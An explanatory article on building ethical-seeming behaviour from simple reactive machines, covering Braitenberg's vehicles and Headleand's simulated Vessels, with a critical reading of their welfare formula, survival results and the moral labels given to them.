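# Ethical agents built up from simple reactive machines, and whether added complexity makes them moral

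## Reactive machines and the idea of building ethics from the bottom up

Researchers in machine ethics try to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Most start from an ethical theory or a list of rules and look for a way to program it. Some start instead with a machine that only turns sensor readings into movement. They add one part at a time, let the machine run among others like it, and watch for behaviour that people would call selfish, considerate or self-sacrificing.

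The clearest example is Christopher Headleand's doctoral thesis at Bangor University in Wales, *Simulating Ethical Behaviour in Virtual Characters* (2016). Headleand designed a series of simulated machines, called Vessels, that charge their batteries at a light and display their own welfare as a coloured light. Headleand took the method and the first circuits from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, whose short book *Vehicles* (1984) presents thought experiments about simple machines.

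The Vessels and the early Braitenberg vehicles are reactive agents, which means their current sensor readings directly set their actions, with no planning and no model of the world. This can be written as a(t) = f(s(t)), where s(t) is the readings at time t and a(t) is the action. The wiring fixes f, so the same readings always produce the same action. A chess program is not reactive, because it compares possible future positions before it moves.

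### Braitenberg's first vehicles

Vehicle 1 has one sensor at the front and one motor at the back. The stronger the reading, the faster the motor runs. The vehicle can only go forward, and it changes direction only when friction or a bump pushes it off course. If the sensor measures temperature, the vehicle runs fast in hot places and slowly in cold ones, so it spends more time in the cold. Course notes from Sarah Lawrence College describe it as appearing to "like" cold regions and "dislike" hot ones.

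Vehicle 2 has a sensor and a motor on each side, and motor speed is again proportional to the sensor reading. It steers by turning its wheels at different speeds, so it swings left when the right wheel is faster. In Vehicle 2a each sensor drives the motor on its own side. A light on the left speeds up the left wheel, and the vehicle turns away. In Vehicle 2b the wires cross, so a light on the left speeds up the right wheel and the vehicle turns towards the light, gaining speed as it goes. Braitenberg called 2a a coward and 2b aggressive, in passages reproduced in notes from the University of Sussex. If the light is directly ahead of 2a, both wheels turn equally fast and the vehicle may run straight into it.

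In Vehicle 3, a stronger sensor reading slows the motor instead of speeding it up. The University of Worcester's *Braitenberg Vehicles* points out that this can only work if the motors already run in the dark. In Vehicle 3a, each sensor inhibits the motor on its own side, so the vehicle turns towards the light, slows and comes to rest facing it. Braitenberg called this love. In Vehicle 3b, the inhibiting wires cross, so the vehicle slows near a light but turns away from it. Braitenberg called this vehicle an explorer and described it as liking the nearby source while watching for others.

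To illustrate the differences, suppose a light is ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right sensor reads 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that an exciting wire sets wheel speed, in centimetres per second, to 10 × reading, and an inhibiting wire sets it to 10 − 10 × reading.

| Vehicle | Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | Turn | Braitenberg's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
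| 2a | same side, excites | 8 | 4 | right, away from the light | fear |
| 2b | crossed, excites | 4 | 8 | left, towards the light | aggression |
| 3a | same side, inhibits | 2 | 6 | left, towards the light | love |
| 3b | crossed, inhibits | 6 | 2 | right, away from the light | exploration |

The wheel speeds differ by 4 in every row, so if the wheels are 10 centimetres apart, all four vehicles turn at 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees, per second. Vehicle 2b (aggression) and Vehicle 3a (love) turn in the same direction, but they move at different speeds once they face the light. When both sensors read 0.9, Vehicle 2b travels at 9 centimetres per second and Vehicle 3a at 1. At a reading of 1.0, Vehicle 2b hits the light at full speed and Vehicle 3a has stopped. This difference in behaviour comes entirely from uncrossing two wires and changing a plus to a minus.

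Braitenberg then gave Vehicle 3c four pairs of sensors, for qualities such as light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter, and mixed the kinds of wiring. He wrote that anyone watching it would have to admit that it has a system of values, and even knowledge. He knowingly applied this moral vocabulary very early in the series, to a machine with no memory. He had warned at the start that readers would feel tempted to use psychological language although "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves."

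### Uphill analysis and downhill invention

Braitenberg drew a general lesson from these machines, which he called the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". It is easier to build a machine and see what it does than to work out the mechanism of a finished machine by watching it. One reason he gave is that many different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour, so observation alone cannot establish which one a machine uses. He also argued that inferring a mechanism from behaviour is induction, which requires searching for a path, whereas predicting behaviour from a known mechanism is deduction. Finally, he noted that people who analyse a mechanism from outside tend to overestimate its complexity.

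Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson (2010), in *From Bricks to Brains*, a book on teaching cognitive science with LEGO robots, argue that people make this overestimate because they neglect the surroundings. They show a tangled line that a robot drew with a pen as it wandered over a sheet of paper. Someone trying to reproduce the line would probably write a long program of turns and pen strokes. The robot was a Vehicle 2, with two light sensors and two motors, and most of the tangle came from the path of the moving light it was following.

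Research on crickets offers a less artificial case. A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards his song. Because she can pick out one singer among several, biologists had typically supposed that she needs one mechanism to locate the sound and another to analyse it. Dawson and his co-authors describe how Barbara Webb and Tom Scutt built a robot with only four artificial neurons, two for hearing and two for turning. Each hearing neuron excited the turning neuron on its own side and inhibited the other. The robot found the song, did worse when the experimenters altered the interval between syllables, and chose between competing songs. It did this without a separate part for analysing songs, using only the timing of the neurons and the distance between the ears. Webb and Scutt concluded that much of the evidence for song analysis in crickets could not rule out their simpler model. They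 were right to limit their conclusion to this, since real crickets may still have the extra mechanism.

The law is encouraging for machine ethics because it suggests that considerate behaviour might need much less machinery than moral philosophy would lead one to expect. It is also a warning, because an observer who infers a considerate mechanism from considerate behaviour is making the kind of inference that Braitenberg thought people get wrong.

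### From four wires to fourteen types

Braitenberg's book describes 14 types of vehicle, each of which keeps the essential parts of its predecessors and adds something. Vehicle 4 introduces nonlinear responses. A motor may speed up as the light grows stronger and then slow down past a certain point, so that the vehicle approaches a lamp, veers off, circles back and veers off again. Other versions respond only above a threshold and seem to ponder before they move. Vehicle 5 has networks of threshold units, which can carry out simple logic. Vehicle 6 introduces a rough form of natural selection, in which someone carelessly copies the vehicles that survive on the laboratory table, so that the designs vary.

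The next additions are more ambitious. Shalizi lists them in order in *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, a 1997 review of the book. An imaginary wire called "mnemotrix" conducts better the more often the elements at its two ends are active together, which gives the vehicle associations. Built-in ways of representing space and time follow. A second imaginary wire, "ergotrix", strengthens when the element at one end is active shortly after the element at the other, so the vehicle registers which events tend to follow which. Later types add a control on runaway excitation, which produces trains of thought, then a predictor, and finally egoism and optimism.

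Headleand observes that the early chapters contain detailed schematics and the later ones become abstract and vague, which probably explains why most people who build or simulate the vehicles stay with types 2 and 3. This vagueness matters for any argument that ethics can grow by small additions. A predictor is a much larger addition than a crossed wire, and with the later types a reader can no longer check that each addition is small.

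Headleand also finds the first hints of ethics in the later types. In Headleand's reading, Vehicle 11 learns which of its behaviours draw reactions from other vehicles and comes to favour or avoid them. Headleand likens this to deontology, the family of ethical theories that judge an act by whether it follows a rule, and sees Vehicle 14 as an ethical egoist. The comparison with deontology stretches the meaning of "rule". In Shalizi's account, the new wire picks up regularities, which are facts about what usually happens, not about what anyone ought to do. Shalizi also remarks that the book never explicitly discusses altruism. The Vessels address that subject with the simple wiring of Vehicle 3.

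Engineers were also building real robots on a similar plan. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the subsumption architecture. Most robots then sensed their surroundings, updated an internal model, planned, and only then acted. Brooks instead stacked layers that each ran all the way from sensing to action, and let higher layers override lower ones when necessary. Dawson and his co-authors use this scheme in a LEGO copy of the "tortoise", a light-seeking robot that the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built around 1950. Level 0 drives, level 1 steers, level 2 responds to ambient light and level 3 avoids obstacles. The builder can run the robot with one level, then two, then three, and see what each contributes. Dawson and his co-authors list advantages that include robustness, handling several goals at once, and speed without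 any modelling of the world. Brooks also argued that the reactive approach could be a model for all natural intelligence, but working robots are not enough to establish a claim that large.

### Three ways to build a moral machine

The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" ethics come largely from the philosophers Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach and their collaborator Iva Smit. In *Artificial Morality* (2005), they compared top-down, bottom-up and hybrid strategies, argued that each needs its own criteria of success, and described the field's main goal as designing machines that act as if they were moral agents. In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), they proposed to postpone the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and to concentrate on whether its behaviour satisfies appropriate norms.

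A top-down designer programs an ethical theory or a set of rules into a machine. In an interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen recalled that the idea began when he asked whether the theories of Kant or Bentham could be computed at all. The approach is attractive because its ethical standard is explicit. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* argues partly from predictable behaviour and decisions that people can scrutinise. Headleand cites similar arguments from Nick Bostrom, who thinks decision trees are easier to inspect, and from Michael and Susan Anderson, who hold that a machine can justify its choices only if it represents its principles explicitly.

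Ethical theories are hard for a machine to apply in real situations. A utilitarian machine, which should choose the act with the best total outcome, has to predict consequences from incomplete information, and the theory doesn't specify when it should stop predicting and act. Rules can conflict, as the three laws often do in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Philosophers also disagree about which theory is correct, so the designer has to choose one before the question is settled.

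Bottom-up designers let moral behaviour arise from simpler parts, from learning or from evolution. Wallach (2007) also includes an engineer's tuning of a system towards some goal. Designers don't need a complete moral theory first, and Headleand, drawing on Wallach's work, adds that such systems suit situations with several goals or confusing information. Headleand also prefers reactive systems because they avoid the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which effects of an action matter without going through everything that stays the same. Reactive agents do avoid this problem, but they do so by predicting nothing, so they cannot weigh consequences either.

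Wallach's main worry about evolving moral machines is what to select for. A breeder can select fast robots by timing them, but it is hard to say what would count as the survival of the "most moral", and greed may be essential to evolution. Bottom-up systems are also harder to predict and explain. If a driverless car kills a pedestrian, someone will have to explain what it did, and they may not be able to give an explanation a court could use if the car's behavior came from many interacting parts.

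Hybrids combine the top-down and bottom-up approaches. Headleand's example is a "moral reasoner" by Matthijs Pontier and Johan Hoorn for medical decisions. It has three goals (doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy) and weighted links between those goals and the available actions. Its judgements matched those of professional ethicists on the cases its designers tried. But Pontier and Hoorn set the weights by hand, so people who disagree about values, as they do over top-down designs, will also disagree about what the weights should be.

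The Vessels belong on the bottom-up side because no Vessel calculates with an ethical theory. Headleand did, however, choose a theory for each design, such as egoism or utilitarianism, and then look for wiring whose effects would resemble it. Dawson and his co-authors warn against building with a result in mind. They describe a student who wanted one light-seeking robot to follow another in a convoy. The robots never formed a convoy, and she was so intent on getting one that an outsider had to point out the other interesting things they were doing.

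### What would count as success

Headleand separates two kinds of machine that other writers often treat as one. An artificial ethical agent is "capable of acting according to a set of morally defined considerations", which may come from an outside source such as its designer. An artificial moral agent must work out its own concept of moral behaviour. It makes unsupervised decisions "with reference to an understanding of right and wrong", and others can hold it accountable for them. Headleand doubts that current technology can produce an artificial moral agent but holds that artificial ethical agents already exist.

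A third definition covers only conduct. An action is "ethic-like" if it "appears ethical, without necessarily being driven by genuine ethical concerns." The slightly wider term "moral-like behaviour" means behaviour that an observer would describe in moral terms, whatever produces it.

The definition of an artificial ethical agent does not specify whether "acting according to" a consideration means that the machine's behaviour happens to fit it or that the consideration guides the behaviour. Many machines qualify under the first reading, including a lift door that reopens when it touches someone, but it is far from obvious that any Vessel qualifies under the second. Headleand calls the Vessels the simplest examples of artificial ethical agents, but also says that they are not meant to be ethical in the way a living creature may be.

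It helps to separate three claims about these machines. The most modest is that their behaviour looks moral. Evidence for this comes from observers, preferably ones who do not know what the designer intended. A stronger claim is that the behaviour is emergent, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and comes from the interaction of the parts without being written into any of them. Observers' impressions are of little use for this claim, which has to be tested by comparing the wiring with what the machines do together, using one of several competing theories of emergence. The most ambitious claim is that the mechanism producing the behaviour is ethical reasoning. Defending it requires showing what the internal states represent and how they affect the choice of action, and also saying what moral agency requires, which philosophers disagree about.

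Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. Vehicle 3a looks affectionate, but anyone can derive its approach to a lamp from two subtractions, so its appearance does not establish emergence. The cricket robot's sensitivity to song did emerge from the interaction of its parts, but nothing inside it analysed the song. Ethical reasoning may not need emergence. If a programmer managed to write Bentham's calculation of pleasures and pains directly into a machine, that machine would be a candidate for ethical reasoning even though nothing had emerged.

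## Seeking a light and backing away from collisions

Headleand designed the Vessels to find the simplest mechanism that can exhibit ethical behaviour. In the thesis, Headleand calls the test the Two Lights experiment, after the lamp that charges the Vessels and the coloured light that each Vessel carries. A Vessel charges better the closer it gets to a lamp, and its battery slowly drains when it moves away. Headleand describes a Vessel as dead when its battery is empty.

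### How the simulation works

Headleand built the simulation in NetLogo, a programming environment for running many simple agents at once. For each run, Headleand placed 15 Vessels of one agent class in a square world 26 units on a side, with one, two or three lamps, and ran the simulation for 10,000 time steps. Headleand repeated each combination of agent class and number of lamps 200 times and counted the survivors. The world wraps, so a Vessel that leaves by one edge reappears at the opposite one and cannot get stuck in a corner. Headleand chose 15 Vessels by trial so that they would meet often without overcrowding the world.

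Each Vessel is one unit across. Its two light sensors reach 5 units, and each covers a 60-degree wedge pointing 45 degrees to the left or right. A Vessel can therefore detect a given lamp from at most 79 of the world's 676 square units, or about 12 per cent. The Vessels have no mass, so they cannot push one another. A Vessel that runs into another stops until the way is clear.

Headleand concedes that survival is not an ideal measure of ethical behaviour but uses it because it gives a number to compare. A class could score well while behaving inconsiderately, so the survival figures need reading alongside descriptions of what the Vessels did.

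### The welfare formula

Two things raise a Vessel's welfare value: being close to a lamp and having a battery more than half full. Two things lower it: having a battery less than half full and being hit by another Vessel. Headleand compares the first pair to eating and contentment, and the second to hunger and trauma. The thesis combines them in one formula:

V = ((d − r)/(R − r) × 0.5) + (p − 0.5) − b

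- V is the welfare value, from −1 (pure red) to +1 (pure blue).
- d is the Vessel's distance from the lamp.
- R is the greatest distance at which the Vessel can still charge.
- r is the distance at which the light reaches full strength, so that moving closer brings no further benefit.
- p is the charge in the battery, from 0 to 1.
- b is 0.5 if another Vessel has hit this one, and 0 otherwise.

As printed, the first term grows as the Vessel moves away from the lamp, but according to the text of the thesis, pleasure grows as the Vessel gets closer. The fraction must be meant to read (R − d)/(R − r). Suppose that r = 1, R = 5, d = 2, p = 0.6 and b = 0. The printed formula gives (1/4 × 0.5) + 0.1 = 0.225, and the corrected one gives (3/4 × 0.5) + 0.1 = 0.475. If the Vessel moves out to d = 4, the printed formula's result rises to 0.475 and the corrected one's falls to 0.225.

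The mistake is probably only in the write-up. One of Headleand's pictures shows Vessels crowded around a lamp, each labelled with its welfare, and those in the middle have a welfare of 1. The published formula would give a Vessel in full-strength light a welfare of at most 0.5.

The error also doesn't change how the first two classes of Vessel behave, because the welfare value has no effect on their motors and only sets the colour of a light that neither class can detect. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, makes a similar point with a simulated agent that had access to a hungry partner's energy level but helped only when the partner's distress fed into its own regulation.

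### The Egoism Vessel

The Egoism Vessel is wired like Vehicle 3a, so it turns towards a lamp and stops near it. Nothing in its wiring responds to other Vessels. Headleand describes it as motivated entirely by self-interest and says it appears "unconcerned" when it blocks another Vessel that is close to death.

Egoism Vessels died in two main ways. Some ran down their batteries just outside charging range because earlier arrivals had parked around the lamp and blocked the way. Others died on the way there, when two Vessels met head-on and each stayed still, waiting for the other to move. In one single-lamp run that Headleand illustrates, five Vessels died in jams like this. Headleand also calls the design short-sighted, because a Vessel heads for the nearest lamp even if that lamp is crowded and another is free.

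On average, 7.2 of the 15 Vessels survived with one lamp, 8.8 with two and 9.0 with three. These figures do not support Headleand's claim that the number of survivors is proportional to the number of lamps, which would mean about 14 survivors with two lamps. Tripling the lamps added fewer than two survivors on average, and the third lamp added only 0.2. This suggests that with two or three lamps many Vessels died because they got in one another's way, even though there was charging space elsewhere. The thesis does not confirm this, because it does not count deaths by cause.

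The illustrated runs also make the results look better than the averages do. Headleand's three-lamp picture shows only two dead Vessels and supports the comment that the "vast majority" survived, but three-lamp runs averaged six deaths.

### The Hedonism Vessel

The next class keeps the light-seeking wiring and connects four bump sensors to the motors. A hit from behind briefly speeds up both motors, so the Vessel moves forward. A hit on one side speeds up one motor, so it turns away. A hit on the front reverses both motors, so it backs away. The Vessel approaches lamps as Vehicle 3a does and turns away from collisions much as Vehicle 2a turns away from light. Headleand calls it the Hedonism Vessel because it reduces its own pain as well as seeking pleasure.

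Mean survivors out of 15 were as follows.

| Agent class | One lamp | Two lamps | Three lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | 7.2 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Hedonism | 10.0 | 10.7 | 11.4 |

Hedonism Vessels with one lamp did better than Egoism Vessels with three, so in this world, adding a few wires from the bump sensors saved more Vessels than adding two lamps.

The thesis does not report how much the results varied between runs, but the gap with one lamp is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Each run has between 0 and 15 survivors, so the standard deviation cannot be much above 7.5, and the standard error of an average over 200 runs cannot be much above 0.53. Even at these upper limits, the gap of 2.8 Vessels would be more than three and a half times the gap's own standard error. The gap of 0.2 between two and three lamps for the Egoism Vessels could easily be due to chance.

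About a quarter of the Hedonism Vessels died even with three lamps, though Headleand calls their survival rates with two and three lamps very high. With a single lamp, those at the edge of the crowd sometimes could not get close enough to charge.

### Why escaping a bump looks courteous

Headleand writes that the bump sensors make the Vessel appear courteous, because it seems to make room for others. Suppose Vessel A, with some clear space ahead of it, has parked near a lamp. Vessel B arrives behind A, cannot get past and hits A's rear sensor. A's motors speed up briefly and A rolls forward. B moves into the gap and starts to charge, so to an observer A appears to have given up its place to a Vessel in need.

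A has no information about B's battery and would have moved the same way if B had been fully charged. Its response still tends to help Vessels in need, because well-charged Vessels mostly stand still beside the lamp, so those that bump into others from behind are mostly still trying to reach it. A bump is therefore a rough sign of need, although A doesn't treat it as one.

Headleand also observes that these Vessels give way only if they can stay inside the charging zone, as if they were unwilling to put themselves at risk. Their wiring does not estimate risk or detect the edge of the zone. A simpler explanation is that the bump response is brief, and when it ends, the light sensors steer the Vessel back towards the lamp.

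Some of the extra survivors would probably have survived with any reaction that got a stuck Vessel moving again. Liu, Werfel and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives*, simulated agents that each head for a goal and stop when a neighbour appears in front of them. Agents that always aimed straight at their goals stayed jammed in small clusters. Random variation in their headings broke up the jams but made their routes longer. Agents that aimed straight and chose a random direction only when blocked reached about twice as many goals as those with random variation in their headings.

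That last rule resembles the Hedonism Vessel's response to a bump on the front. A random turn can free both agents, although it isn't an act of consideration. The comparison fits head-on jams better than crowding around a lamp, because the agents in Liu and colleagues' simulation received a new goal as soon as they reached one, so they never stayed in place.

Evidence from real robots also suggests that people read this kind of movement as giving way. In *Back-off*, Reinhardt, Prasch and Bengler studied robots that meet pedestrians at narrow passages. They start from the view that standing still, as an Egoism Vessel does when it meets another, is a poor way for a robot to show that it is yielding. They had 167 people judge videos of four ways of moving, and the robot that backed away was the easiest to understand. The movement can be small, as in an earlier version that Reinhardt and Bengler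 (2021) describe in *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots*, where the robot reversed by only 19 centimetres.

Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026), in *Look Further*, had 42 people walk along a mock hallway towards a delivery robot. Participants rated the robot as more polite when it moved aside from eight metres away than when it slowed down nearby or kept a constant speed, though not significantly more polite than when it stopped. At a blind corner, how the robot moved made no significant difference to its politeness ratings. Some participants said they liked signs that the robot had recognised them. The results support Headleand's impression of courtesy only indirectly, because the robots in these studies moved before anyone touched them, whereas a Hedonism Vessel moves only after a collision.

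### The inner circle and the outsiders

When Hedonism Vessels crowd around a single lamp, they settle into two groups. The first to arrive form what Headleand calls the inner circle, closest to the lamp. They charge best and stay almost still, shifting a little around the lamp when something bumps them. The later arrivals, which Headleand calls outsiders, twitch, circle and try to push inwards. Their welfare is typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and in the runs Headleand observed, only outsiders died.

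Headleand describes the Vessels in the inner circle as calm and relaxed and those outside it as agitated, and compares the arrangement to a class structure with social climbing. Headleand told the BBC in *Meet the 'ethical' robots that behave like penguins* that the outer Vessels were "panicked and swerving around", and that people who watch the agents start to anthropomorphise them.

All the Vessels have the same wiring, so the difference must come from where they are. Strong light slows both motors, so a Vessel close to the lamp almost stops, while one further out moves faster. The outer Vessel drives towards the lamp, hits the Vessel in front, reverses, and then turns back towards the lamp. Its neighbours do the same and hit it from the side and from behind, so the outer Vessels form a ring that never settles.

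Being stuck at the edge of a crowd causes both the outsiders' low welfare and their restless movement. Their low welfare does not cause the movement, because their motors do not respond to it. With the same r and R as before, an outsider at d = 4 with a 90 per cent charge has a corrected welfare value of 0.525. A bump cuts this to 0.025 and also sets off the motors, so the colour of its light and its movement change together without either affecting the other.

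Occasionally a Vessel on the outside finds a gap and pushes into the centre, and a member of the inner circle ends up outside. The newcomer then slows to a stop, and the displaced Vessel starts to twitch and circle. This suggests that their behaviour depends on position rather than on calm or anxious temperaments. It also means that Vessels in the "upper class" are there mostly because they started nearer the lamp or happened to point the right way.

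### Whether "egoism" is the right name

*Towards ethical robots* (Headleand, ap Cenydd and Teahan, 2016), a conference paper on the Vessels, reports simulating egoism and comparing the simulation with the normative theory, which concerns what people ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines ethical egoism as the claim that I morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises my self-interest. It distinguishes this from psychological egoism, the claim that each person's only ultimate aim is her own welfare.

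The Egoism Vessel cannot apply egoism as a normative theory. According to the thesis, egoism is a form of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and a consequentialist agent needs in principle to evaluate those results before it acts. A reactive agent like the Vessel cannot do this. By contrast, *Blueprints for machine ethics* (2024) implements ethical egoism as a decision-making algorithm. Psychological egoism, a claim about motives, does not fit the Vessel well either, because the Vessel's welfare value does not influence its movement.

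Headleand could reply that "egoism" means only that the Vessel does what an egoist would do. The thesis's test for each class is whether its behaviour looks like the theory.

Even then, the match is poor. An egoist might reasonably join a crowded lamp if the free one was out of sight. But an egoist stuck head-on against someone else would back off, since it loses very little by doing so and staying put is fatal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard argument that egoists do best by acting as if other people mattered, because they need others' cooperation. By that standard, the Hedonism Vessel is the better egoist. With one lamp, Hedonism Vessels had an average survival chance of 67 per cent, against 48 per cent for Egoism Vessels. But all the Vessels in a run had the same wiring, so these figures do not show whether a lone Hedonism Vessel would benefit from backing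 off among Egoism Vessels.

"Hedonism" has a similar problem. In ethics, according to the thesis, it is the theory that people ought to maximise their pleasure, minus any pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* describes psychological hedonism as the version of psychological egoism in which the only self-interested motives are pleasure and avoiding pain. A collision counts as pain for a Vessel only because Headleand's formula subtracts 0.5 for it. If the formula added 0.5 instead, the light would turn bluer at every collision, and the Vessel would back away exactly as before.

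## Sensing others' distress and switching between rules

The Egoism and Hedonism Vessels cannot detect the red or blue lights that show one another's welfare. For the next agent classes, Headleand added a colour sensor to detect these lights and called it an empathy sensor. The sensor turns nearby lights into a number that speeds up or slows down the motors, and its name does not imply that the agent feels anything.

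### How the empathy sensor works

In Headleand's original design, the sensor has two channels. Red light increases the power to both motors and blue light reduces it. Suppose one Vessel has parked beside a lamp and another is stuck behind it. The rear Vessel is losing charge, so it glows red. The front Vessel is charging, but the collisions lower its welfare and turn its light purple. The front Vessel's sensor therefore picks up more red than blue, so its motors start and it moves off, which looks to an observer like making way.

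The simulation replaces the two channels with a single average. Every Vessel within 5 units gets a weight that falls with its distance d:

w = 1 − d/5

The reading is the weighted average of the welfare values h of those Vessels:

reading = Σ(w × h) / Σw

A negative reading acts like red light and a positive one like blue. The thesis gives no formula for converting a reading into motor speed, so a worked example can show only the direction of the effect.

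Headleand used the sensor in two classes that differ in whose welfare they count. The Utilitarianism Vessel counts every Vessel in range, including itself at distance 0 and weight 1. The Altruism Vessel counts only other Vessels whose welfare is 0 or below.

Suppose a Vessel beside a lamp has a welfare of 0.8. A neighbour 1 unit away has a welfare of −0.6 and a weight of 0.8, so it contributes −0.48. Another, 2 units away, has a welfare of −0.4 and a weight of 0.6, so it contributes −0.24.

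- A Utilitarianism Vessel reads (0.8 − 0.48 − 0.24) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.6) = 0.08 / 2.4, or about +0.03, and stays.
- An Altruism Vessel reads (−0.48 − 0.24) / (0.8 + 0.6) = −0.72 / 1.4, or about −0.51, and moves off.

If the Utilitarianism Vessel's own welfare falls to 0.5, its reading is (0.5 − 0.72) / 2.4, or about −0.09, and it also moves away from the light, because of its own need. The tipping point in this example is a welfare of 0.72. In full-strength light, with nothing hitting the Vessel, the corrected welfare formula gives a value equal to the battery charge, so a Vessel with an 80 per cent charge would stay and one with a 50 per cent charge would leave, although the fuller one needs the light less. This happens because the average does not distinguish the Vessel's own distress from a neighbour's, and the motors respond to both in the same way.

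The same wiring is useful to a Utilitarianism Vessel away from the lamps. With no neighbours, the vessel senses only its own welfare, so it speeds up as its battery runs down and searches more ground.

Headleand says that the distance weighting always gives a Vessel some preference for its own needs. No single neighbour can have a greater weight than the Vessel itself, but several together can easily outweigh it. In the worked example, the Vessel's own welfare makes up 42 per cent of the average. With five neighbours 1 unit away, it would make up only 20 per cent.

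Reactive robots had used a similar quantity before. In *Modeling Self Satisfaction and Altruism to handle Action Selection and Reactive Cooperation* (2000), Simonin and Ferber defined a robot's "empathy satisfaction", E, as the average satisfaction of its neighbours, on the same scale from −1 to +1. They combined it with the robot's own satisfaction, P, as (1 − α)P + αE, where α is an altruism factor between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. A Utilitarianism Vessel has no fixed α. The equivalent figure is 0.58 in the worked example and 0.8 in the crowd of five.

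Headleand describes the thesis as the first to apply the reactive approach to simulating ethics. This seems right for ethical theories, since Simonin and Ferber wanted altruism mainly to coordinate robots and keep them out of one another's way. But the idea of a reactive agent that responds to its neighbours' average welfare was at least 16 years old by then.

### Taking turns at the lamp

With two or three lamps, the Utilitarianism Vessels spread out among them. When one approached a crowded lamp, either it or a Vessel already there would leave, and usually came across another lamp. Egoism and Hedonism Vessels had often crowded around whichever lamp they started near.

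With one lamp, an inner circle and a group of outsiders formed, as they did with the Hedonism Vessels. As the welfare of the inner circle rose and that of the outsiders fell, the inner Vessels drove outwards and the outsiders took their places. This cycle continued throughout the run. An average of 11.5 of the 15 Vessels survived with one lamp, 12.2 with two and 13.8 with three, more than the Hedonism Vessels in all three settings.

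Speeding up takes a Vessel away from a lamp even though its light sensors steer it towards the lamp, probably because the lamp isn't solid. One of Headleand's pictures shows Vessels sitting on top of the lamp, so a Vessel that is facing it when it speeds up can drive across it and out on the other side. The lamp is then behind the Vessel, where neither light sensor can detect it.

Headleand also observed that these Vessels typically left only when they had a reasonable charge, which gave them time to reach another lamp. This is probably a result of timing, because the Vessels near the lamp keep charging while the outsiders run down their batteries. By the time there is enough red light to start the motors of the Vessels near the lamp, most of them have some charge to spare. Prudence is a weaker explanation, since a fuller battery makes the reading bluer and so makes a Vessel less likely to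 leave.

### The comparison with penguins

Headleand likens this rotation to the huddles of emperor penguins, which move around so that each bird gets a share of the warmth. The comparison describes the rotation well, but it isn't evidence that the Vessels' rotation depends on concern for others, because rotation also occurs in a model of penguins that have no such concern.

Waters, Blanchette and Kim (2012), in *Modeling Huddling Penguins*, simulated birds that try only to reduce their own heat loss. At each step, their program calculated the wind and temperature around the huddle, found the bird on the edge losing the most heat, and moved it to the most sheltered place on the edge. Birds in the interior stayed still. As birds left the windward side, they exposed the ones behind them, so in a huddle of 100 every bird eventually spent some time in the wind. With a little random variation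 added, the birds took turns much more evenly than they would have if the program had picked the next bird to move at random.

Waters and colleagues allow that real penguins may sometimes make sacrifices for the huddle. They note that their simulated huddles did not have the shape that would best conserve the group's heat, which may mean that real birds take some account of their neighbours. They claim that penguins can share warmth evenly without doing so.

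The Utilitarianism Vessels also move in the opposite direction from the penguins. Vessels with the best places drive out of them, while exposed penguins move to shelter and leave the sheltered ones exposed.

### The Altruism Vessel

Headleand imagined making an Altruism Vessel by shielding the empathy sensor from the Vessel's own light. According to a footnote, a shield could not block the light completely, and coded infrared or radio signals would work better. Headleand also imagined adjusting the two colour channels to produce different "personalities". A "Charitable" Vessel would ignore blue light and respond fully to red, while an "Elitist" one would ignore red and settle among contented neighbours. The simulation used only the Charitable type.

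These Vessels left a lamp as soon as a Vessel with low welfare came near, and with several lamps they wandered from one to another. They spent so little time charging that many died. Headleand traced their paths and found that the dead Vessels had either driven away from a lamp or run out of charge on the way to one. On average, 4.9 survived with one lamp, 6.3 with two and 7.4 with three. Egoism Vessels did better in all three settings.

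Headleand told the BBC, "We saw some agents that were sacrificing themselves to save others." The traced paths fit the description of agents sacrificing themselves, as long as sacrifice does not require an intention. The phrase "to save others" is harder to defend, since about two thirds of the Vessels died when there was one lamp.

Two features of the wiring probably explain why so many sacrifices saved so few Vessels. When a distressed Vessel arrives, every Altruism Vessel within 5 units moves, even though the newcomer needs only one space. A Vessel that takes a vacated place has the same wiring, so it leaves when the next distressed Vessel arrives, whether or not it has had time to charge.

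The results provide little evidence about altruism as an ethical theory, although Headleand suggests that they seem to support philosophers who criticise it as destructive because it places little value on the individual. An altruistic person who wanted others to live would have good reason to stay alive to help them, and would not give up a place that nobody could use. But the Altruism Vessel's motors respond to nearby distress even when its battery is almost empty and it is blocking no one.

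In the thesis, Headleand attributes the drop in survival to making the Vessel ignore its own welfare. But the Altruism Vessel also ignores neighbours with positive welfare. Suppose the worked example had a third neighbour, 1 unit away, with a welfare of 0.9. It would contribute +0.72 and cancel the other two. A Vessel that ignored only itself would read 0 and get no push from its sensor, while the Altruism Vessel would still read −0.51 and leave. Without a class that has only one of these changes, nobody can tell which caused the extra deaths.

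### Switching off the sensor

Headleand's next design, the Value Vessel, adds a "value system", a set of ethical responses ranked to settle conflicts between them. The thesis's example is a driverless car that must avoid pedestrians, and must protect its passengers unless that would mean hitting a pedestrian. The Value Vessel's first rule is to preserve its own existence. Its second is not to prevent others from preserving theirs, unless giving way would break the first.

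The circuit is much simpler than the rules. It adds a relay to the Altruism Vessel. While the Vessel's own welfare is positive, the empathy sensor stays connected and the Vessel behaves altruistically. When its welfare falls below 0, the relay disconnects the sensor. Strictly speaking, the Vessel then becomes a Hedonism Vessel, because its bump sensors still work, although Headleand says it becomes an egoist. It remains a reactive agent, since its own welfare is just one more current reading.

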